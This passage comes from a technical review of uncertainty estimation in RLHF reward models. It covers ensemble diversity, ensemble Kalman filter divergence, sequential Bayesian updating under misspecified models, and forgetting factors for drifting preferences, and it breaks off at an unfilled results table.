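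With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, or about 310 updates, the method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Part of that gain comes from updating the language model as choices arrive. The rest depends on ranking pairs by uncertainty, which an ensemble can still do if its spread is uniformly too narrow. The report gives win rates but no calibration results, so it doesn't show whether the spread was the right size.

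### Continuing with replay

*ActiveUltraFeedback* keeps every comparison in a buffer. After each round, it continues training its reward heads from their previous parameters, using a random sample of the buffer, up to a fixed size, as a stand-in for the full dataset. An old error can therefore persist for a while, but retraining on old comparisons gradually corrects it.

Replay corrects the ensemble's average reward more reliably than its spread. If all heads train on the same sample, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the gaps between them keep shrinking, just as they do on new data. To counter this, the training loss penalises each head for moving away from its own random initialisation, and this penalty decays exponentially over the rounds.

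The anchor should weaken as comparisons accumulate. Because the loss averages over comparisons, Bayes' rule would make the anchor's strength proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons collected. An exponential schedule eventually falls much faster. If the strength halved every ten rounds, it would fall to about a thousandth of its initial value after 100 rounds, compared with about a hundredth under Bayes' rule. Late in a long deployment, the anchor would do little to keep the heads different from one another.

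### How members become alike

Shared pretraining reduces diversity before the first preference arrives. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared the first part of a run and then continued separately. Compared with fully independent runs, the share of spread lost was about

0.857 · (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

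When ensemble members share half the training run, their spread falls by 63%, and sharing 90% would reduce it by about 82%. This measure of spread behaves like a variance, so the standard deviations fall by about 39% and 58%. Ensembles that trained only low-rank adapters had between a quarter and half the spread of full copies branched from the same checkpoint.

These percentages come from next-token predictions and may not carry over to rewards. The direction of the effect probably does, because the members of most reward ensembles share far more than half of their training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached nine extra heads to a partly trained reward model. The heads had 20,480 trainable parameters in total, in a 9.34-gigabyte network. Because all the heads use the same features, their disagreement cannot reflect anything those features omit.

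Independent starts do not guarantee diversity either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that members with independent starts converged to very similar predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) warns that a reward ensemble trained without regularisation can collapse in the same way. Before each retraining, its method resets the members that do worst on the newest preferences. This restores disagreement, but some of it may arise only because the reset members have had less training.

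Forcing ensemble members to differ has a similar drawback. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized similarity between members, the spread rose at every model size, but mostly because the individual members got worse.

Updating can also increase disagreement among ensemble members. *Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model* (2022) shows that members that had agreed on an early image task came to disagree on it as they learned later tasks, because each forgot it differently. An ensemble trained only on new preferences could thus become too uncertain about old kinds of answers and too certain about current ones.

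### Measurements over time

No published study appears to have tracked the spread among the members of a reward ensemble over successive updates. The closest measurement is in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), which computed how much the predicted reward for the same event varied from one update to the next. This measures the reward's stability over time, which could be high or low in a collapsed ensemble.

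*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) tracked diversity among language models during reinforcement learning. The models started from identical parameters but trained on separate shares of the data. A measure of how much their answers differed in meaning rose from 0.0258 to 0.0873 and then stayed between 0.083 and 0.089. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues likewise found that, after an early phase, the spread of independently trained models changed little with more data. A collapse in diversity is therefore not inevitable, at least when ensemble members have separate data or separate training histories. Neither result covers the common case of reward heads that share both their data and their training history.

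### Filter divergence in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have long experience with ensembles that become too narrow. The ensemble Kalman filter keeps a set of simulated atmospheres, runs each forward with the forecast model, and then corrects them all with new observations. For a single quantity measured directly, the correction to member j, in the form that Li and colleagues give, reduces to

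xⱼ ← xⱼ + K · (yⱼ − xⱼ), with K = P/(P + R).

P is the variance across members, R is the variance of the measurement noise, and yⱼ is the observation plus separate noise for each member. *Opal.jl* (2026), a software framework for such filters, explains that the noise is added to avoid underestimating the variance after the correction. The separate noise in the one-weight ensemble has the same purpose.

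The corrected variance tends to come out too small. Whitaker (2011), in *Developments in Ensemble Data Assimilation*, notes that the ensemble typically has many orders of magnitude fewer members than the model's state has dimensions. Whitaker and Hamill (2002) trace part of the problem to the corrected variance, PR/(P + R), depending nonlinearly on P, the variance before the update. If P and the observation error variance R are both 1, the corrected variance should be 0.5. But if the ensemble's sample estimate of P is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the estimate is right on average while the corrected variance averages 0.47, which makes the ensemble overconfident.

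When P is too small, K is too small, and the filter gives new observations too little weight, a problem called filter divergence. Suppose the quantity is fixed, P starts at 1, R is 1, and every update leaves P 10% too small. After 50 updates, the next observation gets a weight of 0.05% instead of the correct 1.9%, so new data barely change the estimate.

The usual remedy is covariance inflation, which multiplies every member's distance from the average by a factor ρ slightly above 1, and therefore the variance by ρ². In the example, ρ = 1.054 would cancel the error exactly. Checking the inflation is routine, and DTC's *EnKF Diagnostics and Tuning*, a guide from a US centre for testing weather models, tells users to look at the spread inflation after each run.

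Inflation is often not enough. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tested two ways of generating the US global forecast ensemble, one of them an ensemble Kalman filter, and both gave too little spread at medium range. In *High Dimensional Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2025), a filter with inflation diverged in 63% of runs on a 40-variable test system, even though it used the correct model. *Enhancement of Large Eddy Simulation for the prediction of an intake flow* (2025) notes that scaling the distances between members achieves little once they nearly coincide.

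Some filters estimate fixed parameters, which makes them more like reward models. *Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation for Material Model Characterization in High-Velocity Impact* (2025) describes ensembles that collapse before their average reaches the true values. When an ensemble has collapsed and its predictions also conflict with the data, the paper's method widens the parameter spread back toward its initial relative size.

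### Where the parallel fails

The weather changes between observations, and running the forecast model can push ensemble members apart again. When preferences are fixed, there is no such step, and the posterior should keep narrowing. Constant inflation would eventually stop the narrowing. With ρ² = 1.2 in the example above, the variance would level off at 0.08 however many observations arrived.

A Kalman filter computes the weight of new data from the spread, whereas a reward ensemble trained by gradient descent takes its step size from the learning rate, so its members can agree perfectly and still learn from the next batch. A spread that is too small instead does harm through the reward penalties and deferrals that depend on it. If the system also uses the spread to choose which comparisons to label, something closer to filter divergence can occur, because a pair on which all members make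 the same mistake looks uninformative and the system seldom requests a label for it.

Inflation is also harder to apply to neural networks. Moving each network's parameters away from the ensemble average may produce networks that fit no data. A developer could instead scale the differences between the members' rewards, but would need to choose the scaling factor ρ. Forecasters can compare their ensemble's spread with errors measured later, but standard preference datasets don't allow this check, so they give little basis for choosing ρ.

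## Whether approximation is the cause: near-exact inference and wrong models

Laplace, variational and ensemble methods all store an approximation of the posterior. Computing each posterior more accurately can remove the errors this approximation causes, but not those caused by wrong assumptions about how people choose. If a reward model makes such assumptions, exact updating can put more and more probability on a wrong answer.

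### Handing on a near-exact posterior

In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) found that VCL retained old tasks barely better than ordinary training on a sequence of five digit tasks with one shared output layer. They suspected that the variational approximation was the cause, so they replaced it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that uses the slope of the log posterior to make long moves through parameter space. If run for long enough, HMC samples every region in proportion to its exact posterior probability.

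Their main test had five tasks. Each task was to separate circles from squares in one part of a plane, and the boundary between the two classes continued from left to right from one task to the next. Every task used the same two labels, as batches of preference data do. The network had 10 units per hidden layer and fewer than 200 parameters. For each task, they ran 20 sampling chains, discarded the first 1,000 steps of each and kept the next 10,000.

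The samples, like the members of an ensemble, do not provide a density to use as the next prior. Kessler and colleagues therefore fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussians, to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task. They chose the number of Gaussians by how well the mixture predicted held-out samples. They also tried normalising flows, which use neural networks to represent more flexible densities, but these were unstable as priors.

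The same network reached a test accuracy of 1.0 when trained on all five tasks together. Over ten random seeds, the sequential version still forgot earlier tasks and did little better than VCL with a shared output layer. VCL with a separate output layer for each task clearly beat both, which suggests that the separate layers, rather than the posterior, preserved performance on the old tasks. A second set of five toy tasks gave similar results.

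Exact Bayesian updating would not have caused the forgetting, because the exact posterior after five sequential updates is the same as the joint posterior, and the joint fit solved all five tasks. The error must have entered during the sequential updates. Kessler and colleagues attribute it to the density fit, in which they say the mixture removed probability mass from regions that later tasks needed.

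A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that, after the first task, the region of parameters that can solve both of the first two tasks has a posterior probability of one in a million. The 200,000 samples would probably include none of these parameters, and a mixture fitted to those samples might give the region a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. If 30 new labels are each twice as probable in that region as elsewhere, together they multiply its odds by about a billion. The exact posterior then favours the region by about 1,000 to 1, while the approximate one still gives it a probability of about one in a million.

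The checks on the mixture could not have detected such a loss. Networks drawn from it were as accurate on the current task as networks drawn by HMC, but those draws come from the bulk of the posterior, and the next task may depend on its tails. Farquhar similarly argues that simple distributions over a deep network's parameters often predict well after a single fit, but that the parameter distribution itself matters in some cases, including continual learning.

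The sampler may be partly responsible for the failure. Kessler and colleagues checked that the chains had converged, and HMC found good solutions under the original prior in the joint run. Neither result rules out chains getting stuck when the prior is a mixture with separate peaks. Fitting one mixture to the samples from joint training would help narrow down the cause. If networks drawn from that mixture solved all five tasks, the mixture family could represent the final posterior, and the failure would come from repeatedly using each fitted posterior as the next prior.

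The experiment therefore shows that even a tiny network's posterior is hard to pass on. A linear reward head on frozen features is an easier case because its posterior has a single peak.

### Exact updating of a wrong model

Kessler and colleagues also give an example with no approximation. A model estimates a single mean from Gaussian observations, updating in closed form after each one. The first 110 observations come from a distribution centred on −1 and the next 110 from one centred on 1. The estimate moves to −1 and then drifts back to the overall average, 0, which describes neither group.

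The posterior uncertainty does not reflect this error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the posterior standard deviation after 220 observations is 0.067, so both true means lie about 15 posterior standard deviations from the estimate. A model with two means could have represented the data, but even exact inference cannot recover both means from a model that includes only one.

When the batches are unequal, the estimate moves toward the larger one. With 20 observations from the first group and 200 from the second, it ends near 0.82. Kessler and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks by assuming that the loss is locally quadratic, that a linear approximation of the network is adequate, and that the best weights drift a little between observations. Each weight's new mean is then a precision-weighted average of its old mean and a term from the new data, so a large new task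 can outweigh a small old one.

However, a single exact fit to the same 220 observations would also give 0.82, so sequential updating does not cause most of this. The assumed drift is an exception, since it deliberately discounts older data. Imbalance also does most harm where the batches conflict. If one set of weights fits both, extra data from one batch need not worsen the predictions for the other. Rescaling the batches to count equally, as online EWC does, would move the estimate from 0.82 back to 0, which is still wrong for both groups.

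Kessler and colleagues propose a different model as a remedy, which represents each class by a Gaussian in a learned feature space and updates those Gaussians exactly. On a ten-class digit sequence, it reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 53.0% for VCL with stored examples. The model also trains its feature extractor on 200 stored examples per task, so the gain does not measure the value of exact updating alone.

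### One reward for people who disagree

Preference data create the same difficulty whenever something that affects people's choices is missing from the model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model's input does not identify who is choosing, so the model learns to give lower scores to information that the poorer students need.

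Suppose that 80% of users always prefer the answer without the grant and 20% always prefer the one with it. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39, and after 10,000 comparisons the posterior standard deviation is 0.025. The forecast of 0.8 is correct for a user drawn at random, but each user's actual probability is 0 or 1. The posterior is therefore tightly concentrated around a reward gap that doesn't describe any individual user.

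With three or more answers, even the forecasts for the average user can be wrong. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of users who prefer the first answer in each pair, and the forecasts of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model under two ways of choosing which pairs to show.

| Pair | Actual share | Forecast, all pairs equally often | Forecast, A and B in 80% of comparisons |
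|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

When all pairs appear equally often, B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, uniformly chosen pairs and a sufficiently flexible reward function, the rewards rank answers by their Borda count, the average chance of beating another answer. Here the Borda count is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can fail to select an option that wins every head-to-head contest, as A does here.

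As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around the wrong forecast. With a flat prior and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the 95% interval for the probability that A is preferred to B excludes the correct value of 0.60 throughout. It runs from about 0.34 to 0.51 after 300 comparisons, from 0.40 to 0.45 after 3,000 and from 0.42 to 0.43 after 30,000.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Missing Coefficients* that this narrowing occurs in a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of known scores. For independent comparisons that vary in every direction, the exact posterior concentrates on the weights whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs shown. These weights therefore depend on which pairs are shown as well as on the users' preferences. In the last column of the table, the same users produce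 a model that ranks A first. A system that chooses its own comparisons could reverse its ranking between batches even with fixed preferences and no approximation error.

Choices that depend on context can make the model wrong even when everyone agrees. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles that arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the model assigns equal rewards with growing certainty as data accumulates. If nobody compares C with A, it predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, when the correct figure is 40%. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who attend to only some features of an answer and shows that the fit still converges, sometimes to a ranking that puts the worse answer first.

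Reward models in use also seem to fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that these models favoured one response about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. One of the tested models was trained on aggregated labels, which probably contributes, since a majority label records a 60–40 split as a plain win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The spread of that distribution can reveal hidden context, and unlike epistemic uncertainty, it should not vanish as data accumulate. But anonymous pairwise choices limit what any such model can learn, because a 60–40 split might come from two groups with fixed preferences or from people who each choose the more popular answer 60% of the time. Asking the same person twice would help to distinguish these cases.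 People with fixed preferences would always repeat their choice, while the others would do so only 52% of the time if their two choices were independent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a theorem that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses.

### How large each error is

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, measured both kinds of error in one system. Their algorithm picks the best few of up to 160 items from simulated thumbs-up ratings and pairwise comparisons, and keeps a Gaussian posterior with a full covariance matrix. They scored it by how far the chosen items fell short of the truly best ones. When they replaced the Gaussian with 2,000 samples from the exact posterior in each round, they found that the approximation increased this shortfall by 4% on average and by at most 13%.

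Wrong assumptions about the evaluators could increase the shortfall much more. The algorithm assumed that ratings were correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. When the true figures were 85% and 90%, the shortfall was 41% larger with 80 items and 74% larger with 160 than when the algorithm used the correct figures. Good items received a thumbs-up 97.5% of the time, but the model predicted 84%, so the algorithm became overconfident about the first good items it found and neglected the rest. These results were the most extreme. In 16 of the 18 cases tested, wrong assumptions changed the shortfall by between −9% and 27%.

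The conditions of the comparison favour the approximation. The Gaussian keeps all correlations, and the budgets are small. The paper also does not specify whether each round's Gaussian starts from the previous one or from the original prior, so approximation error may not carry over between rounds. A mean-field posterior passed through hundreds of updates could do far worse. The score also measures selection quality, not interval coverage.

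### Separating the causes

Three comparisons on the same stream of preferences can separate the sources of error:

1. Compare the sequential approximation with the batch approximation, using the same family, prior and optimiser settings. The difference is the cost of updating in sequence.
2. Compare the batch approximation with near-exact inference on all the data, which gives the cost of the family and of imperfect optimisation.
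3. Compare the near-exact posterior's predictions with held-out choices. Errors larger than sampling noise and the posterior's own width can explain point to the model or its prior, or to preferences that have changed since the early batches.

In the example of length and detail, the ratio of error to stated standard deviation after 100 updates was 6.6 when the data were processed sequentially and 3.0 when they were processed in one batch. The mean-field family therefore accounts for a factor of 3.0, and sequential updating for a further factor of 2.2. The model was correct by construction, so the third comparison would show no error from a wrong model.

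A test that changes two things at once can't separate their effects. Zhou and Biyik, for example, tested their filter against a retrained ensemble, so their result mixes the effect of sequential updating with the difference between the two methods. Fitting their Gaussian once to all the comparisons would isolate the effect of sequential updating.

*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a template for the second comparison. It trains a network on several tasks in turn to produce posteriors directly from data, then compares them with samples from long sampling runs. It reports separate errors for the posterior mean and standard deviation, and a distance between the two sets of samples that can also reflect differences in shape. The network does not use one posterior as the next prior, but the same measurements would work for a reward model that does.

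Near-exact inference is infeasible for a whole language model but routine for a small model. Shen and colleagues sample up to 29 reward weights and a noise parameter on ordinary processors, with four chains of 2,000 retained draws. In simulations where their model and prior were correct, nominal 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. A linear head with 512 parameters should also be manageable, but a test with frozen features would leave out any error from updating the hidden layers.

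The third comparison needs held-out choices sorted by kind of answer and, if possible, by group of users. In the three-answer example, if A were compared with B 100 more times, A's share would typically be more than three standard errors above the forecast of 0.42. Pooling different pairs can hide such errors. If A is compared with C as often as B is, the forecasts for A over C and B over C average 0.80, and so do the actual shares, although each forecast is off by 0.18.

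## Forgetting factors and power priors when preferences drift

When people's preferences drift over time, exact updating with fixed parameters predicts new choices badly because it averages over old and new data. The usual remedy is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of older data at each update. It also reduces the weight of older approximation errors.

### Confidence in outdated preferences

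*Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) tested several methods on a stream of 100 batches of 100 yes-or-no outcomes each. The chance of a yes was 0.2 for the first 30 batches, 0.5 for the next 30 and 0.8 for the last 40. Exact updating that assumes the chance never changes ends with an estimate of 0.53 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.005, so the current value of 0.8 is 54 standard deviations from the estimate.

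Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022), in *BAM*, trace this overconfidence to the law of total variance:

variance before a batch = average variance after it + variance of the updated mean.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the posterior narrows on average. This average is over the data that the model itself predicts, and a surprising batch can widen some posteriors, although they state that the result holds whatever the new data look like. A Beta(20, 1) posterior has a standard deviation of 0.045, and a single loss raises it to 0.060. A Gaussian with known noise narrows after every batch. Laplace updates of a linear reward head behave the same way, because the curvature that each batch adds is never negative.

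The narrow posterior also slows learning. Suppose 80% of people prefer detailed answers for 200 batches, and then only 20% do. A model that weights all batches equally needs another 200 batches before its forecast falls to 50%.

### The power prior

A power prior widens the old posterior before the next update. With forgetting factor λ (unrelated to the λ in EWC), the prior for batch t is

p̂ₜ(θ) ∝ qₜ₋₁(θ)^λ · p₀(θ)^(1−λ),

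where p₀ is the original prior. λ = 1 gives ordinary sequential updating, and λ = 0 discards everything learned so far. If both distributions are Gaussian, the result is Gaussian too, with a precision of λ times the old precision plus 1 − λ times the original one.

Repeating this with exact updates gives a posterior proportional to

p₀(θ) · p(Dₜ | θ) · p(Dₜ₋₁ | θ)^λ · p(Dₜ₋₂ | θ)^(λ²) · …

The original prior keeps its full weight, while a batch from k updates ago has weight λᵏ. The batch weights sum to at most 1/(1 − λ). This limit is the effective memory, which is 20 batches for λ = 0.95 and 200 for λ = 0.995.

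The order of the data now matters, as it should when preferences change. In the earlier example, system A won 7 of the first 10 comparisons and 2 of the next 10, and exact updating gave Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45, in either order. With λ = 0.5, the first batch's Beta(8, 4) becomes Beta(4.5, 2.5) before the second batch is added, and the result is Beta(6.5, 10.5), with a mean of 0.38. If the batches are reversed, the mean is 0.53.

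Masegosa and colleagues cite a justification for the power prior. If nobody knows how the parameters change, one can assume only that the next prior lies within some KL divergence of the old posterior. The power prior is the distribution within that limit that is closest to the original prior, so it adds as little information to the original prior as the limit allows.

### Random walks, windows and resets

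Another approach is to assume that the parameters take a random walk and to add a fixed amount to every variance between updates. The proportional increase is then largest in the directions that are already well known. For example, if two directions have variances of 0.25 and 0.01, adding 0.01 to each gives 0.26 and 0.02, which raises the first by 4% and doubles the second. A power prior with λ = 0.95 and a prior variance of 1 gives 0.260 and 0.0105, an increase of 4% to 5% in each case. In a direction that receives no data, the variance grows without limit under the random walk, whereas the power prior returns the distribution to p₀.

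A sliding window gives the last W batches full weight and drops the rest. The system must keep those batches and refit from the original prior at each update, which takes more computation but carries no approximation error forward. A hard reset returns to the original prior when there are signs of a change. Resets respond quickly but discard information that is still valid.

Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, propose a soft reset between these extremes. For a parameter with posterior mean μ and variance σ², and a prior with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², they start the next update from

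mean γμ + (1 − γ)μ₀ and variance γ²σ² + (1 − γ²)σ₀².

The noise term in the soft reset ensures that, without new data, repeated resets lead back to the prior. A factor γ of 0.95 has a much larger effect here than in a power prior. If the posterior has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2 and the prior is N(0, 1), the soft reset gives a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.37, while the power prior gives 2.00 and 0.205. A fixed γ of 0.95 would be a poor default, and the method instead fits γ at every step by gradient ascent on how well the widened prior predicts the new batch.

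### What forgetting does to old step errors

Let e₁, e₂, … be the step errors on the log scale, as before. The power prior multiplies the old log density by λ, and with it any error that the log density contains. Up to a constant, the gap between the approximate posterior and an exact posterior with the same forgetting factor is therefore

Eₜ = eₜ + λ · eₜ₋₁ + λ² · eₜ₋₂ + …

If each step's error is at most ε in size, a forgetting factor λ < 1 keeps the accumulated error at or below ε/(1 − λ). For ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.95, this bound is 0.2, however long the deployment. Without forgetting, a thousand such errors could add up to 10. The bound has the same form as the one for changing states, but it holds for every data sequence, not just on average.

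*Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* (2023) overstates the effect of forgetting when it describes it as removing accumulated approximation errors from the posterior. Forgetting discounts the data at the same rate as the errors, so an approximation that makes the same mistake with every batch stays wrong in the same proportion. The limit on accumulated error is also relative to an exact posterior that forgets, which is less informative than the posterior on all the data. In the Gaussian case, no single ε holds for every θ, because the step errors grow without bound far from the mean.

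The example with length and detail shows both effects. Each batch adds 0.1 units of real information along the contrast between the two weights, and the mean-field projection adds 0.9 units of false precision. Now let λ be 0.95 and suppose that preferences never change. The stored precision follows

Sₜ = 0.95 · Sₜ₋₁ + 0.05 + 1,

which levels off at 21, so the stated standard deviation settles at 0.218. If m is the current estimate of the contrast and x is the new batch's own estimate, the update at that point is

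new estimate = (19.95 · m + 0.1 · x) / 20.1.

On average x equals the true contrast v, so the estimate settles where 0.15 · m = 0.1 · v, which is two thirds of the true value. Averaged over true weights drawn from the prior, this shrinkage contributes 0.111 to the squared error and noise contributes 0.017, for a typical error of 0.357. The table compares this with three alternatives after 1,000 updates.

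| Posterior | Stated standard deviation | Typical error | Error ÷ stated | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, no forgetting | 0.03 | 0.52 | 16 | 9% |
| Mean-field, λ = 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 77% |
| Full covariance, no forgetting | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Full covariance, λ = 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 98% |

Forgetting helps the mean-field posterior a great deal. Even its estimate improves, and without forgetting it would need roughly 40,000 updates to become as accurate. With the full covariance matrix, which had no accumulated error to remove, forgetting raises the typical error almost fivefold. Forgetting removes accumulated error but also discards information, so it helps only when there is enough error to remove.

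The shrinkage comes from the power prior, not the projection, because it also occurs with the full covariance matrix. A memory of 20 batches holds 2 units of information about the contrast, and the original prior, which never fades, adds 1 unit. The 77% coverage is an average over very different cases. The intervals contain the true contrast 99.9% of the time if it is 0, but only 3% of the time if it is 2. The model works worst for people who care much more about one feature than the other.

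Improvement is also slow. The ratio of error to stated standard deviation first rises to about 2.9 near the 40th update, is still 2.5 at the hundredth, and settles only after several hundred. This happens because the mean-field estimate of the contrast keeps 99.25% of its old value at each update, so setting λ for a memory of 20 batches gives a memory of about 134 in the direction where the posterior is most overconfident. If people's preference between length and detail reversed, the mean-field estimate would take 93 updates to change sign, compared with 14 for an estimate that uses a full covariance matrix.

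*Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) defines exponential forgetting, a classical variant from control engineering that discounts the original prior along with the data. In the example, this removes the shrinkage, and the mean-field intervals end up too wide, with 99% coverage. In directions that receive no data, however, the precision decays toward zero and the stated uncertainty grows without limit.

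### Choosing the forgetting factor

A fixed λ has to match the speed of the drift. On the stream of yes-or-no outcomes, λ = 0.9 gives a final estimate of 0.795 with a standard deviation of 0.013, which is consistent with the true value of 0.8. With λ = 0.99, the estimate is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.006, so the posterior is still concentrated around the wrong value. When nothing drifts, any λ below 1 keeps the estimate from converging to the true value, as *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) notes in a control setting.

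Masegosa and colleagues infer λ from the data instead. Their hierarchical power prior gives λ a prior distribution of its own and updates it with every batch. The evidence is the difference between two KL divergences, from the new posterior to the original prior and from the new posterior to the old one. If ω is this difference plus a small constant, the expected forgetting factor is

1/(1 − e^(−ω)) − 1/ω.

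This is 0.5 when ω is zero, 0.9 when ω is 10 and 0.99 when ω is 100. On the artificial stream, the inferred λ fell sharply at both change points, then recovered. A second version gives each parameter its own λ. The table shows the total log-likelihood of held-out data on three real streams, where higher is better.

| Stream | No forgetting | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | One inferred λ | One inferred λ per parameter |
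|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity market | −44.91 | −43.92 | −44.80 | −40.06 | −40.03 |
| GPS traces | −1.93 | −1.89 | −1.92 | −1.86 | −1.74 |
| Bank customers | −19.84 | −19.05 | −19.78 | −19.83 | −19.40 |

Separate forgetting factors gave the best result on the GPS data, where some parameters changed constantly and others hardly at all. The single inferred λ did not capture this difference and soon moved to a value that implied no drift. On the bank data, where drift was slow and steady, a well-chosen fixed λ performed best, but nobody would have known in advance to choose 0.9 over 0.99. *Dirichlet process mixture models for non-stationary data streams* (Casado and Pérez, 2022) applies the idea to clustering by giving each cluster its own forgetting rate.

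Inferring λ would probably not fix the length and detail example. The evidence for forgetting is a large shift from the old posterior to the new one, and false precision along the contrast prevents that shift.

Exponential forgetting also treats a return to earlier tastes as something new. Nassar and colleagues instead keep the old batches and choose which to include in each prior, giving each a weight of 0 or 1. They look for the combination that makes the newest batch most probable, with a penalty for moving far from the original prior. Since 29 past batches give more than 500 million combinations, they use a greedy search. When the true probability rose and fell between 0.2 and 0.8, the method tracked it and recognised earlier states when they returned. Each prior is built from stored data, so approximation error doesn't carry over from one update to the next, though the experiments used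 only models with exact updates. One risk is that the newest batch is counted twice, first to select past batches that agree with it and then as data. The penalty limits this, and the estimates were less smooth without it.

The closest match to a reward head on frozen features is a method for classifying the nodes of a growing network, such as papers in a citation graph. *Online Bayesian Node Classification on Inductive Graphs under Distribution Shift* (Xu, Mateos Buckstein and Lu, 2026) combines a diagonal Laplace update of the last layer with a forgetting factor and a penalty for moving away from the original training solution. It was the only method with both the best accuracy and the best log-likelihood on all five datasets, and on one of them it beat the strongest competitor of a different type by 17 percentage points. The paper presents the rule as a power-prior update, but the rule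 also multiplies the information from each new batch by the optimiser's step size, so the stated precision depends on a tuning parameter unrelated to how much information the data contain.

### Weighting comparisons by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply exponential forgetting to the Bradley-Terry model. They let the reward r(x, y, t) change with time and fit its present value by minimising

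− Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ, T) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ′, T)).

Here σ is the logistic function, T is the present, and person i preferred yᵢ to yᵢ′ at time tᵢ. A power prior would give the same weights. Their method, NS-DPO, uses this loss in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It fits all the data at once, so no approximation error carries over from one update to the next, but it does not produce a posterior.

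In one experiment, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters learned from comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model supplied the labels before a change point and another did so afterwards. When the two models disagreed on most comparisons and the change came late, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. The weights explain much of this gain. With γ = 0.95 and a change at step 81, the new labels are 20% of the data but carry 65% of the total weight, so they outweigh the old labels even if every label has flipped.

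NS-DPO was also more accurate when opinions shifted gradually from those of one country to those of another, at above 60% compared with around 55%. Adding the date to the prompt, which would let the model learn the drift itself, brought no meaningful gain. Without drift, NS-DPO matched DPO. In a small synthetic test, a sliding window of the ideal length eventually did as well as NS-DPO but needed more training steps.

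In their theory, the recommended setting is γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of features and B is the total distance that the true parameters travel. In the synthetic test, B is about 3.1, which gives a γ of 0.94. A developer would not know B in a deployment. For one set of language-model experiments, Son and colleagues computed γ from the change point, which a developer would not know either. Allowing for drift also slows learning. The upper bound on the loss of reward shrinks like n^(−1/4) in the number of comparisons n, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual bound for fixed preferences.

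### Forgetting only where predictions fail

A uniform forgetting factor discards knowledge of every preference, even when only one has changed. For example, someone who starts to prefer longer answers still wants them to be true. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) restores uncertainty only in the directions where predictions have been wrong.

Their system chooses one of several answers for a user and receives a rating for that answer alone. A small network maps the user and the answer to a vector g of 128 features, from which a last layer predicts the rating. A matrix C plays the role of the posterior covariance, and √(gᵀCg) measures the uncertainty of a prediction. After each rating the system does the following:

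1. It shrinks C along g, as in an ordinary Bayesian update.
2. It compares the prediction error with the user's running average error.
3. If the error is larger, it adds 0.01 · (error)² · ggᵀ to C, up to the width of the original prior.

The system then favours answers whose predicted rating plus uncertainty bonus is high, with a larger bonus for users whose ratings it has predicted badly. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if only 5 of 128 equally uncertain directions have changed, uniform forgetting must add about 25 times as much total uncertainty as forgetting in those five alone to have the same effect on them.

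They tested PEARL on PRISM, whose 1,500 participants rated answers from 21 language models. Filtering out near-ties left 5,011 interactions. They trained the network on half of each user's data and then simulated drift by reversing some users' ratings, so that the answer each had rated best became the worst. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

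| Method | No reversal | 25% of users | 50% of users | 75% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
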